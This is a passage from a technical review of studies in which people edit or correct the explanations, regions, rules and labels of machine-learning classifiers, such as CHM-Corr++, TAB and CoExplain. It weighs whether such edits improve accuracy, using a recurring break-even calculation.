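| Wrong | Label stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Label changed but stayed wrong | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Label became right | 65.43% |

People seem to have treated a changed label as a reason for doubt. When the label changed, they rejected wrong original labels 10 to 13 points more often, but they also rejected correct ones about 16 points more often. In one case, new squares changed a correct "Rufous Hummingbird" to "Anna's Hummingbird", which made people more likely to reject the correct label. These opposite effects on accuracy may explain why editing made so little difference overall.

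The edits may not have caused all of these differences. A photograph whose label changes easily may also be harder for a person to judge, for example because it resembles several species. The study could not separate the effect of editing from the difficulty of the photographs because it did not record how the same people would have judged the same photographs without editing.

A changed label was still some evidence that the original label was wrong. The published percentages imply that edits changed about 26% of the right labels and roughly half or more of the wrong ones. In principle, people could use this by trusting labels that stay the same across several choices of squares. But how much this helps depends on how often the model is wrong, and it was wrong far more often in the study than it would be in normal use.

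### What the study could detect

The sample is too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. A 95% interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from about −5 to +6 points. By the same calculation, a study of this size would miss a true gain of five points more than half the time, and marking the squares in the 2022 study improved accuracy by only four points.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. The published test statistic is consistent with a calculation that treats the 70 batches as independent, but the batches came from 18 people, some of whom completed several. If some people were better than others at judging birds, batches from the same person would resemble one another, and the study would contain less information than one with 70 separate people.

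The choice of participants also matters. Nguyen and colleagues chose machine-learning experts because the interface was complex. The experts understood what changing the classifier's inputs meant, but nothing suggests they knew which parts of a bird distinguish one sparrow species from another. A birder might choose better squares and would be more likely to recognise the right label.

The most important limit is that people judged only the original label, so they got no separate credit for finding the right species. The result is therefore evidence that choosing squares doesn't help people check a label much, but it provides little evidence about whether they could use the squares to find a better one. Testing that would require letting them submit a new label as their final answer.

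Nguyen and colleagues suggest two other reasons why editing did not help. Most birds in CUB-200 are well centred and clearly visible, so the model may already use the right regions. When the right species is missing from the 50 retrieved photographs, no choice of squares can help. They expect editing to be more useful in cluttered scenes where the model has difficulty locating the right area.

### The break-even rule applied to both studies

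CHM-Corr is right on 83.27% of CUB-200 test photographs, but only about half of its predictions in these studies are right. The break-even limit in this table is the model accuracy above which human checking lowers the score. The last column applies each group's acceptance and rejection rates to a model with 83.27% accuracy.

| Group | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Break-even limit | Accuracy with model right 83.27% |
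|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, label and confidence only | 89.87% | 41.22% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| 2022, static explanation | 85.99% | 53.45% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 2024, static explanation | 85.21% | 60.13% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| 2024, editable explanation | 86.79% | 59.39% | 81.8% | 82.2% |

CHM-Corr's accuracy is above all four limits, so each group would have done slightly worse than someone who accepted every label. The editable explanation has the highest limit, at 81.8%, compared with 80.3% for the static one in the same study. That advantage comes from a difference of less than two percentage points in how often people accepted correct labels, which could easily be due to chance.

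On the balanced test in the 2022 study, people with CHM-Corr's explanation were about four points more accurate than the label-only group because they rejected more wrong labels, though they also rejected more right ones. At these rates, the explanation would help only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time. Above that, the extra right labels people rejected would outnumber the extra wrong labels they rejected.

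As before, these figures assume that people's rates would stay the same if the model made fewer mistakes.

A changed label is also weaker evidence that the original prediction was wrong when the model is usually right. Of 1,000 ordinary CHM-Corr predictions, about 833 would be right. If edits changed 26% of those, about 220 right labels would change, compared with roughly 90 to 120 of the 167 wrong ones, so most of the changed labels would have been right before the edit.

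For the same reason, a system should not automatically replace the original label with the edited one. It would lose about 220 right answers and gain only 167 even if the edits fixed every mistake. However, people in the study were often exploring how the model reacted, and they might choose squares more carefully if the new label counted.

### Looking at the bird can make the classifier worse

An earlier experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) suggests another reason why choosing squares may not improve the label. They tested a version of CHM-Corr that used up to five squares containing body parts marked in the dataset, such as the beak, tail and right wing. This works like an oracle correction, because it replaces the squares the model chose with squares known to show the bird.

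Accuracy fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%. Using ten marked body parts gave 82.34% and using 15 gave 82.27%, both still lower than when the model selected the squares itself. The model's squares did not always cover the bird.

A square of background may help the classifier because it shows the bird's habitat, or because its embedding carries information about nearby parts of the image, as seems to happen in PEEB. A user who moves the model's attention from leaves to the bird's throat makes a choice that seems sensible to a person, but may be removing information that was helping the classifier.

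The experiment does not rule out a benefit from choosing squares. It used the same list of body parts for every bird, whereas a birder would choose the parts that distinguish the likely species. Some listed parts were also hidden in some photographs, which left the classifier with fewer than five squares. But the results do mean that people cannot assume a more sensible-looking explanation will give a more accurate label.

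### Why moving a box in PEEB does nothing yet

Pham and colleagues suggested letting people correct PEEB's bounding boxes, but moving a box would not currently affect the label. One small network predicts the box from a body part's embedding, and another prepares the same embedding for comparison with the text descriptors, so the score does not depend on the box.

To make the box editable, PEEB would need a rule that connects the new position to a different embedding. It could, for example, compare the user's box with the boxes it would draw from all the other embeddings of the image, and select the embedding with the closest match. If s is the old throat embedding, s′ is the new one and t(c) is the embedding of species c's throat phrase, then

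new score(c) = old score(c) + (s′ − s)·t(c)

Moving the throat box would not change what the other 11 parts contribute, so it could change the order of two species only if their throat phrases differ, as they do for the Eastern Bluebird and the Indigo Bunting. If GPT-4 had given both species the same throat phrase, the edit would raise or lower both scores equally.

This rule would also have to handle hidden parts. PEEB scores them anyway, but if the throat is hidden, the user has no correct place to put its box. A sensible interface would let the user mark the throat as hidden and would then leave it out of the score for every species.

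Even a working rule might not improve the labels. During training, PEEB learned to use the embeddings that its own selection method tends to pick. An embedding from a more accurate position might match the text descriptors less well, just as CHM-Corr did worse with squares on marked body parts. Nobody appears to have tested whether better boxes would make PEEB more accurate, and any benefit from user edits would also depend on how accurately people can draw the boxes.

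### TAB, where editing the map changes the output

In *TAB*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a model in which the displayed image regions do control the output. The model compares two images and describes what has changed, such as the removal of a palm tree. It uses attention, a mechanism that gives each patch of an image a weight, and patches with larger weights contribute more to the result.

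Many models display attention maps, but editing them may not change the model's output. An ordinary attention layer computes several maps (12 in the model that TAB is based on), and a path called a skip connection carries information around them. When the researchers edited the attention map in that model, its descriptions stayed the same.

TAB, short for Transformer Attention Bottleneck, removes these other routes. It uses one map per image and no skip connection around it, so all the information about the image has to pass through the map. If a₁ to aₙ are the weights of the patches and v₁ to vₙ are the information they carry, the layer passes on a version of

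(a₁ + … + aₙ) × (a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ)

The term a₀v₀ comes from a summary of the whole image rather than from any one patch. If the user sets all the patch weights to zero, the first bracket becomes zero and so does the whole expression. The part of the model that writes the description then receives no information about the images and produces a description of no change. This happened for every pair of images in the test, including pairs with an obvious change.

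The researchers also tested ideal corrections. When the model's description was wrong, they replaced its attention map with one that put all the weight on the patch containing the changed object. On a large set of real photographs, the share of descriptions that named the right object rose from 88.92% to 91.49%. For a version of the model that wasn't shown where the changes were during training, the share rose from 86.86% to 91.24%.

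These corrections fixed about 23% of the first version's naming errors and a third of the second's, so most errors remained even when the model's attention was on exactly the right place. The first version had little to gain because its attention already overlapped the changed object in at least 98% of the pairs with a change. The version without location training found the object in only about 32% of those pairs at one resolution. This fits the suggestion that choosing a region helps more when the model's attention tends to be in the wrong place.

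A real user would probably achieve less than this. The researchers corrected only descriptions they already knew to be wrong, so they could not make a correct one wrong. A user would have to find the mistakes first and would sometimes edit a map that had led to a correct description. CHM-Corr++ users, who could edit any prediction, changed about a quarter of the correct ones.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did not test TAB with users. They propose extending it to classification and to general multimodal models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about images. No published study appears to have measured whether people decide more accurately when they can choose the region such a model uses.

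### Early systems that asked people to click on parts

Researchers combined people's knowledge of where things are in an image with a bird classifier long before CHM-Corr. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (Branson, Wah and colleagues, 2010) described the first of these systems, which asked people yes-or-no questions about a bird's features and combined the answers with computer vision. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) added requests such as "click on the beak".

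Their system treated a click as evidence about the position of the whole bird rather than as a fact about one part. It considered many possible layouts of the bird's parts and calculated

support for a species = sum over layouts of P(layout given the image) × P(click given the layout) × P(species given the image and layout)

P stands for probability. A click on the beak raises the weight of layouts with a beak near that point. The click also improves the estimates for the head, breast and tail, because the positions of a bird's parts depend on one another. The middle term allows for inaccurate clicks, so a slightly misplaced click does little harm to the estimates. Neither CHM-Corr++ nor the rule suggested above for PEEB allows for a user's mistakes.

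The system also chose what to ask, by estimating how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty about the species and dividing this by the time the question usually took. A click took about three seconds, compared with nearly eight for a question about a feature. In CHM-Corr++, by contrast, people had to work out for themselves which squares might matter.

Wah and colleagues tested the system in simulation, using answers and clicks they had collected from crowdworkers. Adding clicks reduced the average time needed to identify a bird from 78.8 to 58.4 seconds. The simulation assumed that users would recognise the right species as soon as the system showed it, so it measured speed and not how often people were right.

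In *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) then tested an improved version with 27 people, who each identified ten photographs from CUB-200. The 20 who were new to both birding and the system were right 54% of the time and took an average of 73.7 seconds. The computer vision alone was about 30% accurate at the time. Three expert birders scored 93% and took 31.9 seconds.

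The 54% is encouraging because these people had to name one of 200 species rather than accept or reject a label. But it reflects the whole system, including questions about features and a gallery of example photographs, and the live study had no version without clicks for comparison. The study also did not measure how well the novices could name birds unaided, though five people who tried an ordinary online field guide were slower and less accurate with it.

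The researchers isolated the effect of clicks only in another simulation, where adding them reduced the average time by 11%, from 23.06 to 20.53 seconds, compared with 26% in 2011. The two simulations are not directly comparable, because the later system could also ask multiple-choice questions, but its computer vision was much better at finding the parts of the bird by itself. The system usually asked for a click at the start or not at all, probably because one click was enough to fix the most serious mistake about the bird's position.

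The simulations were too optimistic because users in the live study did not always recognise the right species when they saw it. Novices often settled on a similar bird, such as the wrong sparrow.

### How much could the ideal region help?

Several experiments, none involving users, have estimated the most that a better choice of region could achieve. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each ordinary photograph to 36 sizes and took nine crops at each size, giving 324 versions. They counted an image as correctly classified if the model got at least one version right. By this measure, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, rose from 75.75% to 96.78%.

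| Model and task | How the researchers chose the region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branson and colleagues' classifier, 200 bird species | True positions of the bird's parts | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| CHM-Corr, 200 bird species | Up to five marked body parts | 83.27% | About 81.5% |
| TAB, naming a changed object | True position, for wrong descriptions only | 88.92% | 91.49% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 categories | Best of 324 crops, chosen using the right label | 75.75% | 96.78% |

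The last result looks much better than the others mainly because of how the researchers chose the region. In the first three rows, they picked the place a careful person would point to and accepted whatever the model produced. For ResNet-50, they tried every crop and used the true label to choose among them, so the chosen crop could show nothing a person would consider important.

Trying 324 crops also gives a model many chances to be right by luck. Taesiri and colleagues put the score for random guessing on ImageNet at 32.4%, because 324 different guesses would cover that share of its 1,000 categories. The same number of guesses could cover all 200 bird species. But the improvement on ImageNet is not just luck, because ResNet-50 still reached 94.46% with the 36 most useful crops, where random guessing would score only 3.6%.

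Enlarging and cropping an image well can correct many errors, and some of this benefit doesn't need a person. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, enlarging every image and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. The main objects in that set tend to be near the centre, so a fixed rule could find many of them. Averaging the predictions from several enlarged crops also improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but reduced it on sketches and artworks. A test of user-chosen regions should therefore compare them with automatic cropping.

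A person could help by finding the object when it is small, off-centre or surrounded by others. Finding a dog in a street scene is easy, but a novice can find a bird and still not know which label is correct. To get close to the 96.78%, a user would have to recognise the right answer among the labels that different crops produce. In the CHM-Corr++ study, people accepted the original wrong label about 35% of the time even when their edits had brought up the right species.

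## Do lasting edits to rules and explanations improve the model?

Lasting edits have improved classifiers in several user studies, but mostly on the kind of data the users had in mind. In the 2026 study of CoExplain, an interface for rewriting a model's rules, editing raised average accuracy on one dataset from about 50% to more than 70%, but lowered accuracy on another by 9 to 19 percentage points.

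Users can make lasting edits in two ways. They can rewrite the rules or weights that produce the predictions, or they can mark the parts of an input that the model was wrong to rely on, and the system then retrains the model to ignore them. Nearly all the evidence from real users concerns rewriting. Researchers have tested retraining mainly with corrections they supplied themselves.

### Adjusting the words a classifier uses

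Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) reported an early success in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They asked 77 people to train a classifier to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each topic and used only ten words to make its predictions.

All 77 participants could label more messages. Forty of them could also see which words the classifier used, add or remove words, and drag a bar to change how strongly a word counted towards a topic. The other 37 saw no explanations and had no control over the words. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, a 2022 survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues, calls explanatory debugging the first framework to explicitly use explanations in this kind of interactive training.

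The classifier is a type called naive Bayes, which estimates how common each word is in messages on each topic:

P(word given topic) = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the topic's labelled messages, and p is a small number, usually 1, that keeps the probability above zero. Dragging a bar upwards raises p, as if the word had occurred more often. If "stanley" has occurred twice in hockey messages, raising p from 1 to 4 doubles the top of the fraction from 3 to 6. The system increases p further as the user labels more messages, so the edit keeps its influence.

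After 30 minutes, the people who could edit words had more accurate classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the other group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The people who could edit words also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked.

The advantage disappeared when Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages and ignored the word edits. The group without word controls then scored 0.94 and the group with them 0.87, largely because the first group had labelled an average of 182 messages and the second only 47. With the full vocabulary, the second group's labels alone produced classifiers about as good as the ones they had edited by hand. Much of the benefit of editing may therefore have come from making up for a starting list of only ten words.

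With the ten-word starting list, each action still improved the F1 score about twice as much in the group that could edit, which matters when there are few messages to label. But the study had no group that could see the words without changing them, so it cannot separate the effect of editing the words from the effect of seeing them.

### How CoExplain converts rules into a neural network

Chen and colleagues' CoExplain lets people edit a whole set of rules. It displays the rules as a decision tree, a flowchart of tests, such as "works more than 36 hours a week", that lead to a label. People can read and edit a tree easily, but a neural network is easier to improve with further training, so CoExplain converts between the two.

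To turn a tree into a network, it builds three layers:

1. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons. One switches on when the test is true and the other when it is false.
2. A neuron in the next layer represents each path through the tree. If p and q are the results of two tests on the path, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1). This equals 1 only if both tests are true.
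3. An output neuron for each label adds up the paths that lead to that label and caps the total at 1, because one matching path is enough.

Suppose a tree predicts a high income for married people who work more than 36 hours a week. For a married person who works 30 hours, p (married) is 1 and q (works more than 36 hours) is 0, so the path neuron for "high income" outputs 0.

CoExplain replaces the abrupt switch in the first layer with a smooth curve so that training can move a threshold gradually, for example from 36 hours to 38. It also includes spare neurons with zero weights so that training can add new branches.

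CoExplain turns a network back into a tree by training a new tree to copy the network's predictions rather than the true labels. In the user study, the trees matched their networks on about 97% of predictions, so participants saw a fairly accurate account of the model.

Users can also ask for AI help. One option adjusts only the thresholds, and another can reorganise the whole tree. When it reorganises a tree, CoExplain minimises

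label error + λ₁ × difference from the user's predictions + λ₂ × difference from the user's tree

The last term counts how many parts of the tree CoExplain would have to insert, delete or change. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders to control how far the AI may depart from the original rules. Chen and colleagues added this help after watching 14 people edit rules without it. Most of them preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, but they had trouble choosing thresholds.

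### People predict a model better after writing its rules

The main study randomly assigned 43 people from a university to three groups. Fifteen could only read the model's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 could edit them with AI help. Everyone first received a set of guideline rules as background knowledge, and the two editing groups started their edits from those rules.

Each person worked on three tasks: judging whether someone had a high income, whether a house had a high price, and whether someone had a high risk of heart disease. The model used four or five facts about each case, such as a house's age and living area. People predicted the model's answers for 20 cases per task, first without seeing its rules and then while seeing them. The table shows the share of answers they predicted correctly.

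| Task | Read-only rules | Manual editing | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

Both editing groups did significantly better than the read-only group, by a large margin. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the finding that people learn material better when they produce it themselves.

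But the groups were predicting different models. The editors predicted models that followed rules they had written or revised, starting from guidelines they had just studied. The read-only group studied the same guidelines but then had to predict a model with quite different rules. Turning that model's tree into the guideline tree would have taken an average of 13.7 changes, compared with 3.1 for the manually edited trees and 6.6 for those edited with AI help. The results show that people can predict a model that follows their own rules, but they are weaker evidence that editing helps people understand an unfamiliar model.

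The study also did not measure team accuracy. Participants were told to estimate the AI's prediction and not to give their own, so nobody used the model to decide whether a house was expensive or a patient at risk.

### Which data should the model fit?

Chen and colleagues split each dataset in two, trained the original model on one part and derived the guideline rules from the other, so the rules differed from the model. They split the income and heart-disease records by gender, and the houses by whether they were more or less than 50 years old. The guidelines were meant to resemble textbook knowledge that does not fully fit the cases a model is used on in practice.

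The researchers then measured the final models' accuracy on both parts:

| Test data | Read-only rules | Manual editing | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the model's original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Like the data behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

Whether editing helped therefore depends on which cases the model will be used on. Editing did harm on cases like the original training data, even with AI help, but the edits could be very useful if the model is applied to a new population that the guidelines describe, such as houses of a different age.

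Most real uses would involve a mixture. Let g be the share of future cases that resemble the guideline data. The unedited model's accuracy is then 78.9(1 − g) + 49.5g, and the accuracy of a model edited with AI help is 69.9(1 − g) + 75.7g. The two are equal when

g = 9.0 / (9.0 + 26.2) = 0.26

So editing with AI help is worthwhile if more than about a quarter of future cases resemble the guideline data, while manual editing requires about 47%.

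These thresholds are rough because they use averages over three tasks. The type of explanation also had no statistically significant overall effect on guideline accuracy, although the effect varied between tasks. It is also unclear how much the users contributed. They started from the guideline rules, so loading those rules into the model without any edits might have produced a similar gain. A test of people's own knowledge would need to compare their edited rules with the unedited ones.

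AI help improved the edited models on both datasets and reduced the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4. People accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, so much of the models' improvement probably came from the training algorithm rather than better human judgement.

Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling examples, the more common method. In a simulation of the heart-disease task, retraining needed 148 labelled cases to match the models that people had edited with AI help. They estimate that a person would take about 16 minutes to label that many cases. However, the simulated labels came from the guideline tree, which the editors could see from the start.

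### Removing concepts that worked only in training

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested lasting edits on a problem where the right answers were not in dispute. They trained classifiers on images with a misleading pattern. In one case, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs of keyboards had no cats. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat a cat as evidence of a keyboard.

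Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, edited classifiers for nine problems of this kind. For each problem, they saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and chose which to remove. Removing a concept sets its weight for that class to zero in all later predictions. The volunteers did not learn how their edits affected accuracy until they finished all nine problems.

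| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random removal of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Removal by volunteers | 71.9% |
| Removal guided by test results | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images like the test images | 82.4% |

The clearest evidence that people's lasting edits can improve a model comes from a study in which all 30 volunteers raised average accuracy across nine problems by choosing what to remove from the classifiers, though only eight improved every classifier. The volunteers spent an average of 34 seconds per classifier. Random removal slightly lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from their choices.

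Furby and colleagues note that a later study repeated the experiment. They describe human pruning as "only slightly less effective than fine-tuning", but the volunteers achieved only about half the gain from fine-tuning. The volunteers did achieve over 80% of the gain from removal guided by test results, without seeing any results themselves.

As in the CoExplain study, the choice of test data matters, because the published accuracy covers only the affected class under the new conditions. It does not show whether the edited classifiers became worse at recognising keyboards next to cats, or mislabelled more images of other things. The volunteers' background may also have helped, because people who train models know that a cat in a list of keyboard features is suspicious.

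Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid version, which also uses information from the image that the named concepts don't capture. Volunteers improved its accuracy from 64.2% to 73.6%, about the same gain as for the plain version. In a separate test, the researchers removed the misleading concept themselves and rescaled the remaining weights. The hybrid gained 5.8 points, less than the plain version's 9.3, probably because the unnamed information could still reveal the cat.

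### Retraining a model to ignore marked features

Deleting a concept works only if the model has named concepts to delete. For an ordinary neural network, the user can instead mark the pixels or words that should not have mattered. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such marks into a penalty during training. For one input, the loss that training minimises is

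loss = −Σ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ Σ θⱼ²

where S = Σ log ŷₖ. With many inputs, training adds up the first two terms over all of them.

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In it, yₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. In the second term, xᵢ is one feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and Aᵢ is 1 if someone has marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ measures how much the model's output changes when the feature changes slightly, so this term penalises the model for being sensitive to marked features. The third term keeps the model's weights, θⱼ, small.

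Ross and colleagues penalised sensitivity to irrelevant features instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how sensitive the model should be. When a model is very confident, a small change to even an important pixel may have almost no effect. With a penalty, the model can also still use a feature that someone carelessly marked as irrelevant if the labels strongly support it.

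The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to one corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of training images but only 55% of test images, because it had learned to rely on the shade. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reached on digits without squares.

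The method may require people to mark many images. In another test with simple coloured patterns, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch from one valid rule to another. Fifty marked images were enough when every small batch of training data included some of them.

Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Developers usually set such values by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if the held-out images have the same grey squares, a network that relies on the squares will score well. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

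These experiments show that accurate marks can fix a model, but Ross and colleagues had created the misleading squares and knew where they were. A user would first have to notice the problem. The researchers acknowledge that marking individual pixels is also awkward, because a single pixel means little to a person.

### Explanatory interactive learning

Later work made this kind of marking part of an exchange between the user and the model. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) introduced explanatory interactive learning, in which the system chooses a case and shows the user its prediction and explanation. The user supplies the right label and can also mark parts of the explanation that should not have affected the prediction. The system learns from both. *Talking Back* (2025) describes the label as the basic input and the feedback on the explanation as optional.

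The 2018 paper tested learning only with simulated users who always gave the right label. Its 17 student participants watched example sessions and answered questions about trust, but did not train a model with their own corrections.

In *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization*, Esposito, Calvano and colleagues (2025) propose a way for doctors to correct their system, Rhino-Cyt, which sorts cells from the nose into nine types to help diagnose allergies and inflammation. A doctor can change the cell type, edit the written explanation, or do both, and the system stores the changes for retraining.

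The hard part is turning the rewritten text into something a neural network can learn from. Esposito and colleagues point out that a system could update a decision tree immediately, because each part of the explanation corresponds to a part of the model. For a deep network, they suggest converting the edits into extra training data. But the penalty of Ross and colleagues would require specifying which pixels to use, and a sentence about the shape of a cell's nucleus does not do that. Esposito and colleagues leave tests of accuracy and usability to future work.

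*From explanation to intervention* describes a system for chest X-rays that extracts symbolic rules from an image classifier, links them to regions of the body and shows them in an interface where users can intervene.

### Storing corrections without retraining

Retraining can be slow and is hard to undo if a correction turns out to be wrong. Steinmann and colleagues avoided both problems by giving concept bottleneck models a memory that stores corrections and reapplies them to similar images. Users can inspect the memory and delete bad entries.

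The main design choice is how similar two images must be for the system to reuse a correction. If the limit is too strict, the system rarely reuses corrections, and if it is too loose, the system applies a correction for one bird to a different species. Steinmann and colleagues look for the loosest limit at which reused corrections do not turn right labels into wrong ones.

They compared the memory with the original model and with a model retrained on the same data:

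| Test | Original model | With memory | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory improved accuracy in all three tests, but retraining did better in two of them. On the bird photographs, the published averages imply that the memory was used for only about 5% of images. It raised accuracy on those images from 5.0% to 88.7%.

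The bird test, however, was easier than ordinary use, because Steinmann and colleagues stored corrections for the original test photographs and then tested the model on blurred, recoloured or otherwise distorted copies of them. The test shows that the memory can recognise an altered copy, but it doesn't show whether a correction for one bluebird will help with a photograph of another. The digit tests are more informative about this because they used different images for correction and testing.

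All the corrections were simulated and accurate. Steinmann and colleagues warn that malicious users could store wrong corrections, but an honest mistake would also spread to similar images.

### From a better model to better decisions

Recent studies with real users have often collected corrections without using them to improve the model. In one experiment from *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people reviewed a classifier that sorted textbook extracts into history and computer science. One group corrected the labels and rated the five words that had most influenced each prediction. Another group also made its own list of relevant words. The researchers told both groups that the system would learn from their feedback, but only simulated the updates to keep its performance the same for everyone. The study can therefore show how giving feedback affects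 people's impressions, but not whether the feedback would have improved the model.

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), people reviewed 30 of a model's estimates of the chance that a shot would score and marked any features the model seemed to be using incorrectly. This is the kind of feedback needed to retrain a model, but the researchers collected it to judge the quality of the explanations.

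None of the user studies of lasting edits measured whether people made better decisions with the edited model. A more accurate model should help, but a person who checks its predictions may gain less than the model does. In the break-even rule, decision accuracy is a·r + (1 − a)·w, so if people's habits stay the same,

change in decision accuracy = change in a × (r − w)

The volunteers who removed concepts raised the model's accuracy by 9.9 points. Suppose people using the model accept 85.2% of its right predictions and reject 60.1% of its wrong ones, as the group with static explanations did in the 2024 study of image squares. Their accuracy at accepting or rejecting predictions would then rise by only about 2.5 points, because they were already catching most of the errors that the edits removed. If they also had to name the right label, and did so for half of the errors they caught, the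 gain would be about 5.5 points.

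## How well do people find and correct a model's errors?

People fix obvious errors fairly well, but they miss many subtle ones and spoil some values that were already right. Oracle corrections hide these problems, but a real person has to notice the error, choose to correct it and supply the right value. If n is the share of errors people notice, c the share of those they choose to correct, and v the share of those corrections that are right, then

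share of errors fixed = n × c × v

With n = 0.8, c = 0.7 and v = 0.9, people do reasonably well at each step but fix only about half of the errors. Studies rarely measure the three steps separately. In the sparrow experiment, for example, people left most of the wrong concepts unchanged, but the results do not show whether they missed them or decided not to click.

Much of the evidence on finding and correcting errors comes from data labelling, where people check a model's output before developers use it to train other models. They usually correct the output rather than an explanation, but the work is similar to correcting a box or a concept.

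### Finding the boxes that need moving

Small errors in the position of a detector's box are hard to notice. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to show people where the model is unsure. In the study, 120 people each reviewed 15 images of driving scenes and adjusted the boxes that a detector had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Half of them saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders coloured from blue to red, where red meant that the model was unsure of the box's position.

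The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the true one, a measure called intersection over union:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's box is the same size but 7 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 9,300 pixels and together cover 10,700, so the overlap is 86.9%, which is also the detector's average score in the study. The last column of the table gives the sideways shift that would produce each score for a box of this size.

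| Boxes | Average overlap | Equivalent shift of a 100-pixel box |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 86.9% | 7.0 pixels |
| After ordinary review | 88.28% | 6.2 pixels |
| After review with coloured borders | 88.98% | 5.8 pixels |

Both groups improved the boxes but left most of the error. Ordinary review closed about 11% of the gap between the detector's score and a perfect score, and review with colours closed about 16%.

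The colours had a clearer effect on which boxes people adjusted. Without them, people mostly adjusted boxes that were already good, and they were less likely to adjust a box when the model's confidence in it was lower. With the colours, this pattern reversed. People also spent slightly less time on each image (24.8 seconds instead of 26.7), though the difference was not significant in a stricter analysis.

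A cue like this can also lead people to miss errors. People who saw the colours adjusted fewer of the low-uncertainty boxes, which saves time when those boxes are correct but leaves mistakes uncorrected when they aren't. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to check some low-uncertainty boxes as well.

The improvement in overlap is small and somewhat uncertain. The groups differed significantly, by 0.70 points, but the difference shrank to 0.40 and was no longer significant (p = 0.136) when the researchers controlled for the quality of the detector's original boxes. Each person got a random selection of images, so the group with colours may have started with slightly better boxes. On the medium and difficult images alone, the effect was still significant after the same adjustment (0.55 points, p = 0.040).

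The paper describes the result as complementarity, but no participants drew boxes without the detector. It uses the dataset's original labels as a reference point instead. Three of the researchers redrew the boxes in all 97 images to get a more accurate standard. The original labels scored only 84.7% against this standard, making them less precise than the detector, so an oracle correction based on them would have made the average box worse.

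The redrawing also added 430 objects missing from the original labels. The participants' scores cover only the objects the detector had found, so the study does not show how well people notice a missing box.

### Correcting a box in six seconds

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) studied larger errors in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*. In two experiments, they showed 713 people blurred photographs of faces, each with a box supposedly marking the area that had led a classifier to detect a face. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. People had six seconds to confirm each box or drag it to the right place.

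In the first experiment, each person saw 24 boxes that fitted the face exactly, eight that overlapped it by a quarter and eight that missed it entirely. The score was the share of the true face area inside the person's final box. The table compares people's scores with the scores the same boxes would have received if nobody had moved them, which are calculated from the study's design.

| Original box | Score if nobody moved it | Score after people's review |
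|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong | 12.5% | 69% |
| All boxes | 65% | 76% |

People gained about 56 points on the wrong boxes and lost 20 on the right ones. The review was worthwhile because 40% of the boxes were wrong. If a is the share of boxes that are right and people's scores stay the same, reviewing helps only if

56.5 × (1 − a) > 20 × a

which gives a limit of about 74%. This is the break-even rule again, applied to the position of a box instead of a label.

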